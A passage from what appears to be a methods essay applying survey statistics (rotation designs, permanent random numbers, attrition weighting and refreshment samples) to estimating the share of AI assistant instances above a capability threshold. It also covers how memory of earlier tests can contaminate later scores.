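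Keeping half of the sample and weighting by precision gives about two thirds of the improvement that a full panel would bring, and keeping three quarters gives nearly all of it. Beyond that, retesting more instances makes the estimate of change only slightly more precise and still makes the estimate of the average less precise.

The weights in the table assume the tester knows the correlation. Choosing the weights from the same data they combine makes the result look slightly more precise than it is. Using data from earlier rounds to set the weights avoids this.

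Statistical offices have developed composite estimation much further, and Konrad and Berger review the main methods in *A multivariate regression estimator of levels and change for surveys over time*. Hansen and colleagues introduced the version with a single weight $k$ in 1953, and Gurney and Daly added a second weight in 1965 to account for the difference between retested and new units. The best weights depend on what is being estimated, so estimates for subgroups may not add up to the estimate for the whole population. A tester who tuned the weights separately for coding agents and personal assistants could have this problem.

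A later method, modified regression, treats each unit's previous result as background information about that unit. New units have no previous result, so the statistician has to fill one in. Estimates from the version designed to measure change can also drift away from the true level over a long series. Fuller and Rao addressed this in 2001 by combining that version with one designed to measure levels. Konrad and Berger's estimator handles both rounds together and records which units were in both, so it doesn't need filled-in values. Drift would be particularly misleading for a fleet because it would look like a steady gain or loss of capability. Comparing the composite series with the simple averages every few rounds would reveal it.

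### Patterns of rotation

Designs with the same overlap between consecutive rounds can differ in how long each instance stays and whether it comes back. In the simplest pattern, each instance stays for $k$ consecutive rounds and then leaves for good. Each round then consists of $k$ groups, one of them new, and the overlap with the next round is $(k-1)/k$. According to Cantwell, Canada's labour force survey keeps households for six months and Australia's keeps them for eight.

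If the tester starts with one group and adds another each round, the sample reaches its full size only in round $k$. *Reducing Panel Bias, a Review of Sampling Designs* (van de Pol, 1989) shows this with a four-round schedule. The tester can avoid the wait by drawing all $k$ groups in round 1 and retiring one of them after each round.

With this pattern, rounds that are $k$ or more apart have no instances in common. Van de Pol describes the Dutch statistical office's Private Car Panel, which asked drivers for their odometer readings in four monthly rounds. The panel measured month-to-month changes in mileage more precisely than independent samples had, but had no such advantage for year-to-year changes, because no driver was in the sample both times.

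The US Current Population Survey solves this by interviewing each household for four months, leaving it alone for eight and then interviewing it for four more, a pattern called 4-8-4. In any month, six of the eight groups of households in the sample were also in it the month before (75%), and four were in it in the same month of the previous year (50%).

For an AI tester who runs a round every quarter and wants to compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, 2-2-2 is a better choice than 4-8-4. Under 2-2-2, an instance stays for two quarters, rests for two and returns for two. Under 4-8-4 counted in quarters, instances would return three years after they first joined, and rounds a year apart would share no instances. In the schedule below, each number is how many times that group has been in the sample, including the current quarter.

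| Group's first quarter | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q1** | 1 | 2 | | | 3 | 4 | | |
| **Q2** | | 1 | 2 | | | 3 | 4 | |
| **Q3** | | | 1 | 2 | | | 3 | 4 |
| **Q4** | | | | 1 | 2 | | | 3 |
| **Q5** | | | | | 1 | 2 | | |
| **Q6** | | | | | | 1 | 2 | |
| **Q7** | | | | | | | 1 | 2 |
| **Q8** | | | | | | | | 1 |

From the sixth quarter onwards, every round has four groups. Two of them were also in the sample the previous quarter, and two were in it a year earlier. The next table compares 2-2-2 with other patterns for a quarterly sample of 2,000.

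| Pattern | Tests per instance | Overlap after a quarter | Overlap after a year | New instances each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 1 | 0% | 0% | 2,000 |
| In for two quarters | 2 | 50% | 0% | 1,000 |
| In for four quarters | 4 | 75% | 0% | 500 |
| 2-2-2 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 500 |
| In for eight quarters | 8 | 87.5% | 50% | 250 |

An eight-quarter stay gives the same yearly overlap as 2-2-2 and more quarterly overlap, but it tests each instance twice as often. In the invented fleet, the extra quarterly overlap would lower the standard error of the weighted change only from 0.38 to 0.33 points. For an assistant that may remember its tests, 2-2-2 is better unless quarterly changes matter much more than yearly ones.

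The yearly overlap is useful only if an instance's score still predicts its score a year later. With half overlap and precision weights, the standard error of the yearly change is about 24% smaller than with fresh samples if the yearly correlation is 0.6, but only 9% smaller if it is 0.3. Van de Pol also warns that when many people drop out, the resulting bias may cancel the gain from interviewing people again after a year. A tester could bring back one group as a trial before using the pattern for the whole sample. For patterns not listed here, Cantwell's *Variance formulae for composite estimators in rotation designs* (1990) gives formulas that cover any schedule of repeated interviews.

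A *split panel*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish advocated, combines a fixed panel with fresh samples. The tester could follow 1,000 instances in every round and add 1,000 new ones that take part only once. Any two rounds then have half their instances in common, whether they are a quarter or five years apart. The fixed half provides longer histories than rotation does. The new instances make averages over time more precise, and they have not taken the test before. However, the tester must recruit 1,000 new instances a quarter, compared with 500 under 2-2-2, and keep testing the fixed group indefinitely. A split panel suits a tester who wants to study the history of capable instances, but 2-2-2 gives the same overlap with fewer recruits if the tester only needs quarterly and yearly changes in the share.

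All these comparisons assume equal sample sizes. Cantwell points out that some survey costs arise only at the first interview, and the same would be true of instances if the tester had to obtain consent and connect a test account to the user's tools. A panel could then be larger than fresh samples for the same money. Nijman and colleagues calculated how much the sizes must differ for one design to be better for every purpose. Their model assumes that the correlation between an instance's scores stays the same however far apart the rounds are. At a correlation of 0.6, fresh samples are better for every purpose if they are more than 2.5 times as large as the panel's. A panel with two-round stays is better for every purpose if the fresh samples are less than 0.625 times as large as the panel's. Between these limits, the best choice depends on the purpose. To estimate the share in a single round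 equally precisely, fresh samples would have to be 1.25 times as large as the panel's if the tester uses every earlier and later round of the panel to refine the estimate.

Decades earlier, Eckler (1955) had compared three methods of rotation by cost in *Rotation Sampling* and extended Cochran's work on the best patterns.

### Selecting instances with permanent random numbers

To run any of these patterns, the tester has to find the same instances again, retire them on time and give newly opened accounts a fair chance of selection. Van de Pol describes a method that does all of this by giving each unit one permanent random number. In a fleet of a million instances, each would get a number between 0 and 1 when its account opens. In round 1 the tester takes the instances with numbers below 0.002, about 2,000 of them. In round 2 the tester takes those between 0.001 and 0.003, which keeps about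 half the sample. Shifting the range by 0.0005 instead would keep about 75%.

If a user joins between the rounds and gets the number 0.0015, the new instance enters the sample in round 2, although most others in that part of the range have already been tested once. Newcomers therefore have the same chance of selection as everyone else, and instances that close drop off the list. The sample size will vary by chance by about 45 either way. A tester who needs exactly 2,000 instances can sort the numbers and count from a fixed starting point.

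The 2-2-2 pattern works the same way. The tester divides the range into slices of 0.0005, each containing about 500 instances, and assigns one slice to each quarter. In quarter 10, for example, the sample consists of slices 5, 6, 9 and 10.

The provider can recompute the numbers when needed instead of storing them. Van de Pol cites a proposal by Sunter to compute them from fixed details such as a tax number or date of birth. A provider could apply a scrambling function to each account's identifier and get the same number every time. The raw identifier would be unsuitable because accounts with neighbouring identifiers may have opened in the same week, and older accounts have had more time to accumulate skills.

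An outside tester doesn't need to see the user list either. Van de Pol notes that whoever runs the database can carry out the selection. In AI testing, though, a provider who knows the schedule also knows which instances come next. The tester can limit this by choosing the slice for the new group at random on the day of the round, but the provider would still know which instances were due for a retest.

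Tenants need a different method if the tester selects them in proportion to their number of members. Their sizes change, and so do their chances of selection, but redrawing the sample from scratch each year would lose most of the overlap. Fay, in *The Sample Overlap Problem for Systematic Sampling*, explains a solution by Ohlsson for choosing one unit from each stratum, which is a group of similar units. If $X_i$ is tenant $i$'s permanent random number and $p_i$ its chance of selection, the tester calculates

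$$\xi_i=\frac{-\ln(1-X_i)}{p_i}$$

and selects the tenant with the smallest value. Suppose three tenants have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their random numbers are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Their values are 1.02, 0.74 and 1.78, so the tester selects the 30% tenant. If the chances become 55%, 30% and 15% a year later, that tenant still has the smallest value and stays. If it shrinks to 20% while the largest grows to 60%, the largest takes its place. The sample changes only when the sizes have changed enough to justify it.

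Fay simulated a harder case, in which the two surveys selected areas using different measures of size. The first used nursing-home population, and the second used the number of adults in group homes. Each sample had 34 areas, two from each of 17 strata. Extensions of Ohlsson's method to two units per stratum kept 24.8 areas on average, close to the theoretical maximum of 25.9, while independent samples had only 6.2 in common. Statisticians can assign the method's random numbers after drawing the first sample, provided the numbers are consistent with it, so a tester who began with an ordinary random draw can switch to this method later without starting again.

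Rotation doesn't suit very large tenants. Suppose a business product has two million users and the tester counts the share by user, so a tenant with 40,000 members makes up 2% of the total. If that tenant crosses the threshold, the true share rises by two points. But rotating it in or out of the sample can move the estimate by about as much without any change in the fleet.

The US National Compensation Survey, which measures wages, has the same difficulty with large employers. *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Sampling on National Compensation Survey Earnings Estimates* (Ojo and Ponikowski, 2010) describes how the survey replaces one of five groups of employers each year but includes the very largest employers in all five. An employer counts as one of these if its calculated chance of selection is 100% or more, and it gets a weight of one, so it represents only itself. In the business product,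 a sample of 400 tenants would allow one selection for every 5,000 users, so the tester would include every tenant with 5,000 or more members in every round. These tenants would add no sampling error to the measured change because the tester examines all of them, and only the smaller tenants would rotate.

Ojo and Ponikowski also simulated an alternative that would reduce the burden on employers by placing each one in only one group. Assigning the largest employers to groups at random left the groups badly unbalanced. In the New York area, average monthly pay at these employers differed by up to $5,660 between groups, compared with $260 for other employers. A tester who rotated the largest tenants this way could mistake differences between groups for changes in capability.

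Excluding units already in the sample did less harm when the units were smaller. With five groups, 36% of the national wage estimates were within 5% of the true figure when employers could appear more than once, and 32% when they could not. With three groups, both methods reached about 52%. The effect may be larger where the survey samples a larger share of the population. In the small area of Miami, Oklahoma, where the survey samples 8.7% of employers, precision fell from one group to the next, although estimates for an area that small are volatile anyway. Precision did not fall this way in New York, where the survey samples 0.2%. A provider with millions of personal accounts can therefore retire instances permanently after their last test, but one with a few thousand tenants will eventually have to test some of them again.

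## Users who leave, join or withdraw between rounds

The standard errors so far assume that the fleet contains the same instances in both rounds. But people open and close accounts between rounds, and some panel members will refuse further tests. Kolenikov and Angeles (2005), in *On reuse of clusters in repeated studies*, distinguish members dropping out of a sample from the loss of coverage when the population changes and the sample does not. Drawing a larger panel at the start doesn't solve either problem.

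### Churn and attrition

*Churn* is users or tenants leaving the product, which removes their instances from the fleet. *Attrition* is the loss of instances from the panel for any reason. Churn among panel members causes attrition, but the panel also loses an instance when its user withdraws consent to testing and keeps using the assistant.

| Event | Effect on the fleet | Effect on the panel |
|---|---|---|
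| A user leaves the product | One instance fewer | One fewer, if the instance was a member |
| A user joins the product | One instance more | None, unless the tester adds newcomers |
| A user stays but withdraws consent | None | One instance fewer |
| A user stays but wipes the memory | Same size, but one instance has changed | Same size, and the next test measures the change |

A wiped instance should stay in the panel. If it has fallen below the threshold, the fleet has lost a capable instance, and removing it from the panel would hide that loss. A user who deletes an account and opens another counts as one leaver and one joiner.

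People who simply stop using the product are harder to classify. The fleet consists of instances in use, so the tester has to decide how long an instance can be idle and still count as part of it. Analysts of AI use have chosen very different limits. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts users as active if they sent a message in the past seven days. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* treats some subscriptions as active for up to 400 days after they start, unless YipitData sees a cancellation. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a study of a workplace tool, counts people as retained in any month they use it, even if they skipped the months before.

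A short inactivity limit exaggerates churn. According to the investment firm BOND, about 80% of one week's ChatGPT desktop users return the following week. A seven-day limit would count the other 20% as having left, although many are probably busy or on holiday and will come back to the same memory. A limit at least as long as the time between rounds avoids most of this error. The tester should also keep trying to reach panel members who miss a round. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) calls such absences nonterminal attrition and models them separately from permanent dropout.

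### Three measures of change in one fleet

Suppose a fleet of 100,000 instances has an exceedance share of 2.0% in round 1. Before round 2, 20,000 instances leave, of which only 1.0% are above the threshold. The share among the 80,000 stayers was therefore 2.25% in round 1, and it rises to 3.25% by round 2. Another 30,000 instances join, of which 0.5% are above the threshold.

| | Instances in round 1 | Above | Instances in round 2 | Above |
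|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stayers** | 80,000 | 1,800 (2.25%) | 80,000 | 2,600 (3.25%) |
| **Leavers** | 20,000 | 200 (1.0%) | | |
| **Joiners** | | | 30,000 | 150 (0.5%) |
| **Whole fleet** | 100,000 | 2,000 (2.0%) | 110,000 | 2,750 (2.5%) |

A tester could report a rise of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.25 percentage points. The fleet's share rose by 0.5 points, which is the right figure for judging whether capable instances have become more common among the product's users. Fresh samples estimate it directly. The stayers' share rose by 1.0 point, which is the figure for judging whether the instances people keep using are becoming more capable. A fixed panel estimates it if the tester compares the remaining instances with their own earlier results.

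The rise of 1.25 points comes from comparing the survivors' 3.25% with the original panel's 2.0%, which included the instances that later left. No single group of instances rose by that amount. A tester can easily report this rise by accident by publishing the share among the remaining instances after each round, which would be 2.0% and then 3.25%.

The three figures are connected. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the stayers' shares in the two rounds, $L$ the leavers' share and $J$ the joiners' share. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the first fleet that leaves and $\eta$ the fraction of the second fleet that has joined. Then

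$$P_2-P_1=(S_2-S_1)+\lambda(S_1-L)-\eta(S_2-J).$$

Here $\lambda$ is 20% and $\eta$ is 27%, so the change is $1.0+0.25-0.75=0.5$ points. The change rises by 0.25 points because less capable instances left, and falls by 0.75 points because new instances joined. The survivors' misleading 1.25 points is the sum of the first two terms.

The number of capable instances rose by 37.5%, from 2,000 to 2,750, while the share rose by only a quarter. The number may matter more to someone worried about the total harm that capable instances could do.

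Studies of AI use have separated stayers from joiners in a similar way. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the output of ChatGPT Enterprise, measured in tokens (short pieces of text), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. Total output therefore rose by about six times its starting level, and existing customers contributed almost three of those six, or about half of the growth. These figures measure how much firms used the product, not what their instances can do.

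A tester can't assume that a change in the fleet's share comes mainly from stayers or mainly from joiners, because the mix can differ between data sets. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found strong trends in how a population of users talked to language models, but these came mainly from new users with different habits, while individual users changed much less. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, mostly because existing users changed what they used ChatGPT for.

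### How attrition creates a false rise

Heavy users' instances have had more opportunity to accumulate skills, and heavy users are less likely to leave. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that 19% of weekly users at the most intensive tenth of enterprise customers use skills (saved, reusable instructions), compared with 3% at typical firms. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a data brief on US mobile users, about half of low-frequency users of AI apps stop using them each month, while almost no high-frequency users do.

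Suppose heavy users own 20% of a fleet's instances, and 9% of these are above the threshold. Light users own the other 80%, of which 0.25% are above it, so the exceedance share is 2.0%. The tester draws a panel of 10,000. Before round 2, no instance changes and nobody leaves the product, but some users withdraw consent, so only 90% of the heavy users and 60% of the light users remain in the panel.

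| | Panel in round 1 | Above | Panel in round 2 | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy users** | 2,000 | 180 | 1,800 | 162 |
| **Light users** | 8,000 | 20 | 4,800 | 12 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 200 (2.0%) | 6,600 | 174 (2.6%) |

The panel's share rises from 2.0% to 2.6% although every instance is exactly as capable as before. If the tester treated the rounds as separate samples, the difference would be 2.6 standard errors, which most people would report as a real rise.

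If the same users had closed their accounts instead, and nobody had joined, the rise would be real. Heavy users would own 27% of the smaller fleet, and 2.6% of its instances would be above the threshold. The panel's results would be the same in both cases, so the tester needs to record why each instance is missing.

Counting the capable instances among the original members is a useful check even without knowing why users left, because dropouts can raise the share of capable instances but not the number. Here the number fell from 200 to 174, so the panel provides no evidence of a rise in capability. In the fleet of 100,000, the number among the original members rose from 2,000 to 2,600 despite the departures, so some of the original instances must have improved.

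*How People Use ChatGPT* found that messages per weekly active user rose in every group of users who signed up at about the same time. That average covers only people who are still active, so it would rise if light users left and nothing else changed. But the total sent by the earliest group also reached its highest level ever, which departures can't explain. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but its evidence is less clear because it does not state whether people who had stopped using ChatGPT counted as zero.

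A tester can also remove the false rise by comparing the 6,600 remaining instances with their own first results. Their share was 2.6% in both rounds, so the measured change is zero. This corrects the estimate for the whole fleet only if dropout distorts the share equally in both rounds. *Can I Use a Panel?* (Das, Toepoel and van Soest, 2007) examines several assumptions about dropout, including this one. The assumption fails if heavy and light users' instances change at different rates. For example, if the heavy users' share rises from 9% to 12% and the light users' share stays the same, the fleet's share rises by 0.6 points, but the remaining panel shows a rise of 0.82 points because it contains too many heavy users.

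### Weighting the instances that remain

The usual remedy is to give each remaining instance a weight equal to the inverse of its group's retention rate. A remaining heavy user's instance counts as $1/0.9$, or 1.11 instances, and a light user's as $1/0.6$, or 1.67. In the example without any real change, this gives

$$\frac{162/0.9+12/0.6}{10{,}000}=\frac{180+20}{10{,}000}=2.0\%.$$

The same weights give the correct rise of 0.6 points when the heavy users' instances improve. They reduce precision only slightly in this case, because most of the capable instances belong to heavy users and few of those users dropped out. The standard error of the round 2 share is 0.15 points, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary sample of 10,000.

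Weighting works only if, within each group, the instances that stay have the same exceedance share as those that drop out. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*, meaning random after accounting for known characteristics. It could easily be false, because a company might withdraw when its agent becomes good enough to handle confidential work. Suppose the panel keeps 70% of the heavy users with capable instances and 92% of the other heavy users. Overall, 90% of heavy users would still remain, so the tester would use the same weights, but the weighted exceedance share would be 1.6% instead of 2.0%.

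Dividing users only by how much they use the product may also be too crude. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that people who wrote in more varied ways in their early sessions tended to keep using a language model longer. Varied use might also leave more useful material in an instance's memory. Two people who send equally many messages could therefore differ in how long they stay and in how capable their instances become.

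Das and colleagues also calculate what a tester can conclude without assuming anything about the dropouts. In the example, at least 174 of the original 10,000 instances are above the threshold in round 2. If all 3,400 dropouts were too, the number would be 3,574, so the share is between 1.7% and 35.7%. Limits like these are useful when the characteristic is common and few instances drop out, but rarely for an exceedance share near 2%.

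The weights must also allow for real changes in the fleet. *Combining Cohorts in Longitudinal Surveys* (Carrillo and Karr, 2011) works with a US survey of people with doctorates. New graduates join the population between rounds, and others leave it by moving abroad or reaching the age limit. The survey also drops some eligible members to make room for the graduates. A respondent's weight for each round is the inverse of the product of three probabilities: being selected, being kept in the sample, and responding. People who have left the population get no weight for that round.

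For an AI instance with a 0.2% chance of selection, a 50% chance of staying after rotation and a 60% chance of continued consent, the weight is

$$\frac{1}{0.002\times0.5\times0.6}\approx 1{,}667.$$

The 60% should reflect only refusals by users who are still in the fleet. If 40% of the light users had closed their accounts, weighting up the remaining light users would recreate the old fleet, and the tester would report 2.0% when the current share is 2.6%.

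A simpler solution is for the provider to count the heavy and light users in the current fleet from usage logs and weight the panel to match. If the missing users withdrew consent, heavy users still own 20% of the fleet and the weighted share is 2.0%. If they closed their accounts, heavy users own 27% and the weighted share is 2.6%. The weighting is correct in both cases, even if the tester doesn't know why any particular instance is missing. The provider can also use the logs to define finer groups, such as by account age or number of saved skills.

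But two instances with the same logged activity can still differ in capability. Some users may also withhold their logs. The message samples in *How People Use ChatGPT* exclude people who opted out of model training, as well as deactivated and banned accounts. A provider who leaves out such users should at least report how many there are, so that readers know how much of the fleet the weighted share covers. A reconstruction of an earlier round should include closed accounts, because leaving them out in the fleet of 100,000 would give the stayers' 2.25% instead of 2.0%.

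### Testing the assumption with new instances

A *refreshment sample* is a set of new units that researchers draw from the original population to replace dropouts. Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2001), in *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples*, showed that researchers can also use such a sample to test their assumptions about who dropped out.

Suppose the share of instances above the threshold rises from 2% to 3%, with the same gross flows as in the earlier invented fleet, and users become more reluctant to take part once their instances are capable. The panel keeps 60% of the instances that are above the threshold in round 2 and 80% of the others.

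| True history | Original panel | Still in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Above in both rounds | 150 | 90 |
| Fallen back | 50 | 40 |
| Newly above | 150 | 90 |
| Below in both rounds | 9,650 | 7,720 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **7,940** |

Without weights, the tester finds a share of 2.3% in round 2. The panel keeps 65% of the 200 instances that were above the threshold in round 1 and 79.7% of the other 9,800. If the tester assumes that dropout depends only on the round 1 result and weights each remaining instance by the inverse of its group's retention rate, the estimate rises to 2.5%, which is still too low.

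Das and colleagues describe an alternative model, related to work by Hausman and Wise, in which dropout depends only on the current result. The tester looks for a retention rate $r_a$ for instances now above the threshold and a rate $r_b$ for those below it that would reproduce the known totals from round 1:

$$\frac{90}{r_a}+\frac{40}{r_b}=200,\qquad \frac{90}{r_a}+\frac{7{,}720}{r_b}=9{,}800.$$

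The solution is 60% and 80%, and weighting by these rates gives the correct share of 3.0%. But both models fit the panel's data perfectly, so the panel alone can't show which is right. A refreshment sample can, because it hasn't had the same dropout. If it shows a share near 3.0%, the tester should reject the model that gives 2.5%. Hirano and colleagues also used such samples to estimate a broader class of models in which dropout can depend on results the researcher never observed.

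A refreshment sample must be large to detect a small distortion. A sample of 2,000 has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points, so it can't reliably distinguish 2.5% from 3.0%. For 80% power, the tester would need almost 10,000 new instances, even if the panel's estimate had no error. A small sample would still reveal a large distortion.

Carrillo and Karr point out that Hirano and colleagues assume the population keeps the same members, which isn't true of a growing fleet. In the fleet of 100,000, a new sample from round 2 would show about 2.5%, while a panel without refusals would show 3.25%. This gap arises because the new sample includes joiners and the panel doesn't, so it has nothing to do with dropout. The tester can separate the effects of joining and dropout by checking when each account opened. Newly sampled instances with older accounts are used to check for attrition, and those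 with newer accounts to estimate the figure for joiners. The attrition check also assumes that earlier tests haven't changed the panel's scores.

A rotating panel brings in new instances every round, so the tester can use them for this purpose without a separate sample. In a business product, the tester can also keep the same tenants and draw new members from each one every round. Similarly, the Demographic and Health Surveys return to the same communities about every five years but select new households, according to Kolenikov and Angeles. Keeping the same tenants would reduce the effect of people changing jobs, since their successors could enter the sample, but it would not follow individual members' instances.

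### How fast users leave and join

Published retention figures give a rough idea of how fast a panel would shrink. YipitData followed US customers through emailed receipts for the first half of 2026. Earnest Analytics' *AI Series Part 3* uses older credit card data, and Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* uses business spending records. The quarterly losses in the table below are based on an assumed constant rate.

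| Customers | Published figure | Loss per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT subscribers not paying for Claude (YipitData) | 80.4% remain after six months | 10% |
| ChatGPT subscribers also paying for Claude (YipitData) | 72.5% remain after six months | 15% |
| Paying ChatGPT customers (Earnest Analytics) | 74% remain after three quarters | 10% |
| Customers of most other paid AI tools (Earnest Analytics) | 20–40% remain after three quarters | 26–42% |
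| Businesses paying for OpenAI or Anthropic (Ramp) | About 4% cancel each month | 12% |

The true losses may be higher. YipitData warns that it may miss some cancellations, and a panel would also lose people who keep their subscriptions but refuse further tests.

App users come and go much faster. The January edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Claude lost 46% of its users within 30 days, but only 20% of its power users. The May edition adds that about a quarter of people who have stopped using AI apps return each month. A panel that includes free users will therefore have many gaps, and its light users will drop out much sooner than its heavy ones.

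Churn figures for individual models exaggerate churn from a product, because someone who switches models may stay with the same service. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, found high churn and a rapid decline in most groups of new users. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only about 5% of accounts were still using a newly tried model in the twelfth week.

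A fixed panel of 2,000 that loses 20% of its members each round shrinks as follows. The standard errors are for the change since the previous round, and they assume the same gross flows every round as in the invented fleet described earlier.

| Round | Instances left | Share of original panel | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 100% | |
| 2 | 1,600 | 80% | 0.35 points |
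| 3 | 1,280 | 64% | 0.39 points |
| 4 | 1,024 | 51% | 0.44 points |
| 5 | 819 | 41% | 0.49 points |

By round 5, the panel measures change no more precisely than fresh samples of 2,000 would, but it needs fewer than half as many tests. If the panel lost 10% of its members each quarter, the rate at which ChatGPT loses paying subscribers, it would reach this point in about two years.

Attrition also reduces the overlap in a rotating panel. Under the 2-2-2 pattern, half of each quarter's sample should also have been tested a year earlier. If 20% of the members drop out each quarter, 41% of those due for a yearly comparison are still available, so the yearly overlap falls from 50% to about 20% of the planned sample. With a 10% quarterly loss, it falls to about 33%. A tester who needs yearly comparisons from a consumer product should therefore recruit extra instances at the start.

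Growth can matter even more than losses. ChatGPT had almost 350 million weekly users at the end of November 2024 and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* puts the peak later that year at nearly 800 million. Even if every user from November 2024 had stayed, about half of the weekly users eight months later would have been new or returning, and a fixed panel recruited in November would have missed the new ones.

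Suppose that, in the fleet of 100,000, joiners made up half of the instances in round 2 and everything else stayed the same. The exceedance share among stayers would still rise by one percentage point, and the number of capable instances would rise from 2,000 to 3,000. But the fleet's exceedance share would fall from 2.0% to 1.9%.

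## How a test can change the instance it measures

Comparing a panel with newly drawn instances reveals selective dropout only if earlier tests did not change the panel. *Retest contamination* is a change in an instance's later score caused by an earlier test. It may occur in an assistant with a memory store, which can keep a searchable transcript of the test. People who answer the same survey repeatedly can change too, but they don't keep such a transcript.

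Even rare contamination can look like a real rise in capability. Suppose 2% of a fleet is above the threshold and no instance changes on its own, but the first test leaves one in a hundred of the other instances with a trace that lifts it over the threshold. The share above the threshold in a fixed panel would then rise from 2% to 2.98% in round 2, almost matching the real rise from 2% to 3% in the invented fleet. Traces that lower scores affect the share much less, because few instances are above the threshold to begin with. If one in a hundred capable instances dropped below it, the share would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

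An instance can do better on a repeated test because it remembers the answers, without being more capable, or because it worked out a useful method during the first test and did become more capable. In either case, a tester who treats the improvement as a change in the whole fleet is wrong, because the untested instances learned nothing from the test.

### Six routes from one round to the next

How far the damage extends depends on whether the later test repeats the same items, uses new items of the same kind, or samples the whole skill more broadly. The table gives the expected effects of each route. Researchers have studied the first four routes, but only in benchmarks and simulations.

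| Route | Same items | Similar items | Whole skill | When it could lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instance retrieves the saved test conversation | Raises, most if the answers are in it | Raises if the tasks share a structure | Little effect | It retrieves a failed attempt |
| A background process summarizes the test | Raises if specifics survive | May raise | Small effect | Details from the test replace correct ones |
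| An agent stores a successful procedure | Raises | Raises | May raise | The agent uses the procedure where it doesn't fit |
| Feedback or scores enter memory | Raises | Raises if they identify methods that work | May raise | The feedback is wrong or rewards a shortcut |
| Traces enter a tenant's shared memory | As above, for colleagues too | As above, for colleagues too | As above, for colleagues too | As above, for colleagues too |
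| Logged tests enter later training | Raises for the whole fleet | May raise for the whole fleet | Probably little effect | The logs contain many poor answers |

### Saved conversations and summaries

A test can change an instance most directly through its saved chat history. If the tester runs the test as an ordinary chat, the product saves the transcript, and in the next round the instance may find and read its earlier attempt before answering. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for past context when this is likely to improve a response, and a question almost identical to last quarter's seems likely to trigger that search.

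Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, measured how an agent's score on a task changes after it has stored its first attempt. They gave agents a stream of tasks and kept the model's weights fixed, so only an external text memory could change. Let $x_\tau$ be the task at step $\tau$, $M_\tau$ the memory the agent had when it first attempted that task, and $A$ its accuracy. The average effect of the next $t$ memory updates, over a stream of $T$ tasks, is

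$$\text{BWT}(t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\left[A(x_\tau;M_{\tau+t})-A(x_\tau;M_\tau)\right].$$

BWT stands for backward transfer. With $t=1$, the agent retries each task immediately after storing its attempt and the feedback, which amounts to a retest with no gap. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the gain was often below five percentage points and sometimes negative. Dong and colleagues suggest that many memory updates are shallow because they record the latest attempt without extracting anything reusable.

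A five-point change in the average score is small, but it can have a large effect on an exceedance share. If every instance solves 43% of tasks and needs at least eight out of ten to pass, 2.0% would pass by chance. If every instance solves 48%, 4.2% would pass.

Gains within the stream did not reliably extend to new tasks. On APIBench, where the model writes calls to software interfaces, a system called G-Memory solved 80.8% of the tasks in the stream, compared with 64.5% for the model without memory. On tasks held out of the stream, G-Memory solved 67.5% and the model without memory solved 67.8%. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, all four memory systems did worse on held-out tasks than the model without memory, solving between 58% and 71% compared with 75%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 tasks, which would make the gaps between one and four tasks.

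In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects on similar tasks. They turned existing datasets into streams of tasks, compared more than ten memory designs, and told the agent after each task whether it had succeeded. Agents met each task only once, so the gains came from similarities between tasks. In ALFWorld, retrieving similar past attempts raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 18% to 74%. Averaged over four interactive environments, its success rate rose from 24% to 63%, but on sets of single questions and tool calls it rose only from 54% to 59%.

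Wei and colleagues also found that the strongest memory system helped more on datasets whose tasks resembled each other. The correlation between task similarity and gain was 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only about ten datasets.

The two studies' results on ALFWorld seem to conflict, possibly because Claude started at 18% and could learn how the environment worked from past attempts, while Dong and colleagues' model already solved 75% of the held-out tasks. If so, a capability test with an unfamiliar interface is especially prone to contamination, because instances that have used the interface before have an advantage unrelated to the skill being tested. The tester can reduce that advantage by giving every instance the same worked example at the start of each round.

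A test can also change an instance less directly, through a background summary. A process summarizes what seems worth keeping from the day's conversations and adds the summary to later chats, with or without the original transcript. The older version of Claude's memory, which Anthropic still provides on Enterprise plans, updates its summary every 24 hours.

In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested how well a model retains information through this kind of processing. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it rewrote its text memory from the day's transcript, under a size limit that forced it to drop most of what it had read. After the tenth night, it correctly answered 76% of the answerable questions about earlier conversations. It answered 14% correctly when the memory instead kept only the most recent messages that fit.

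Recall was between 59% and 89% for questions one to ten nights old, with no downward trend. Most of the loss seems to have come on the first night, since accuracy was 8 points lower the next morning than in the evening, when the day's transcript was still available. The questions were about things users had said, so the result indicates how long a trace of a test could last but doesn't measure its effect on a capability score.

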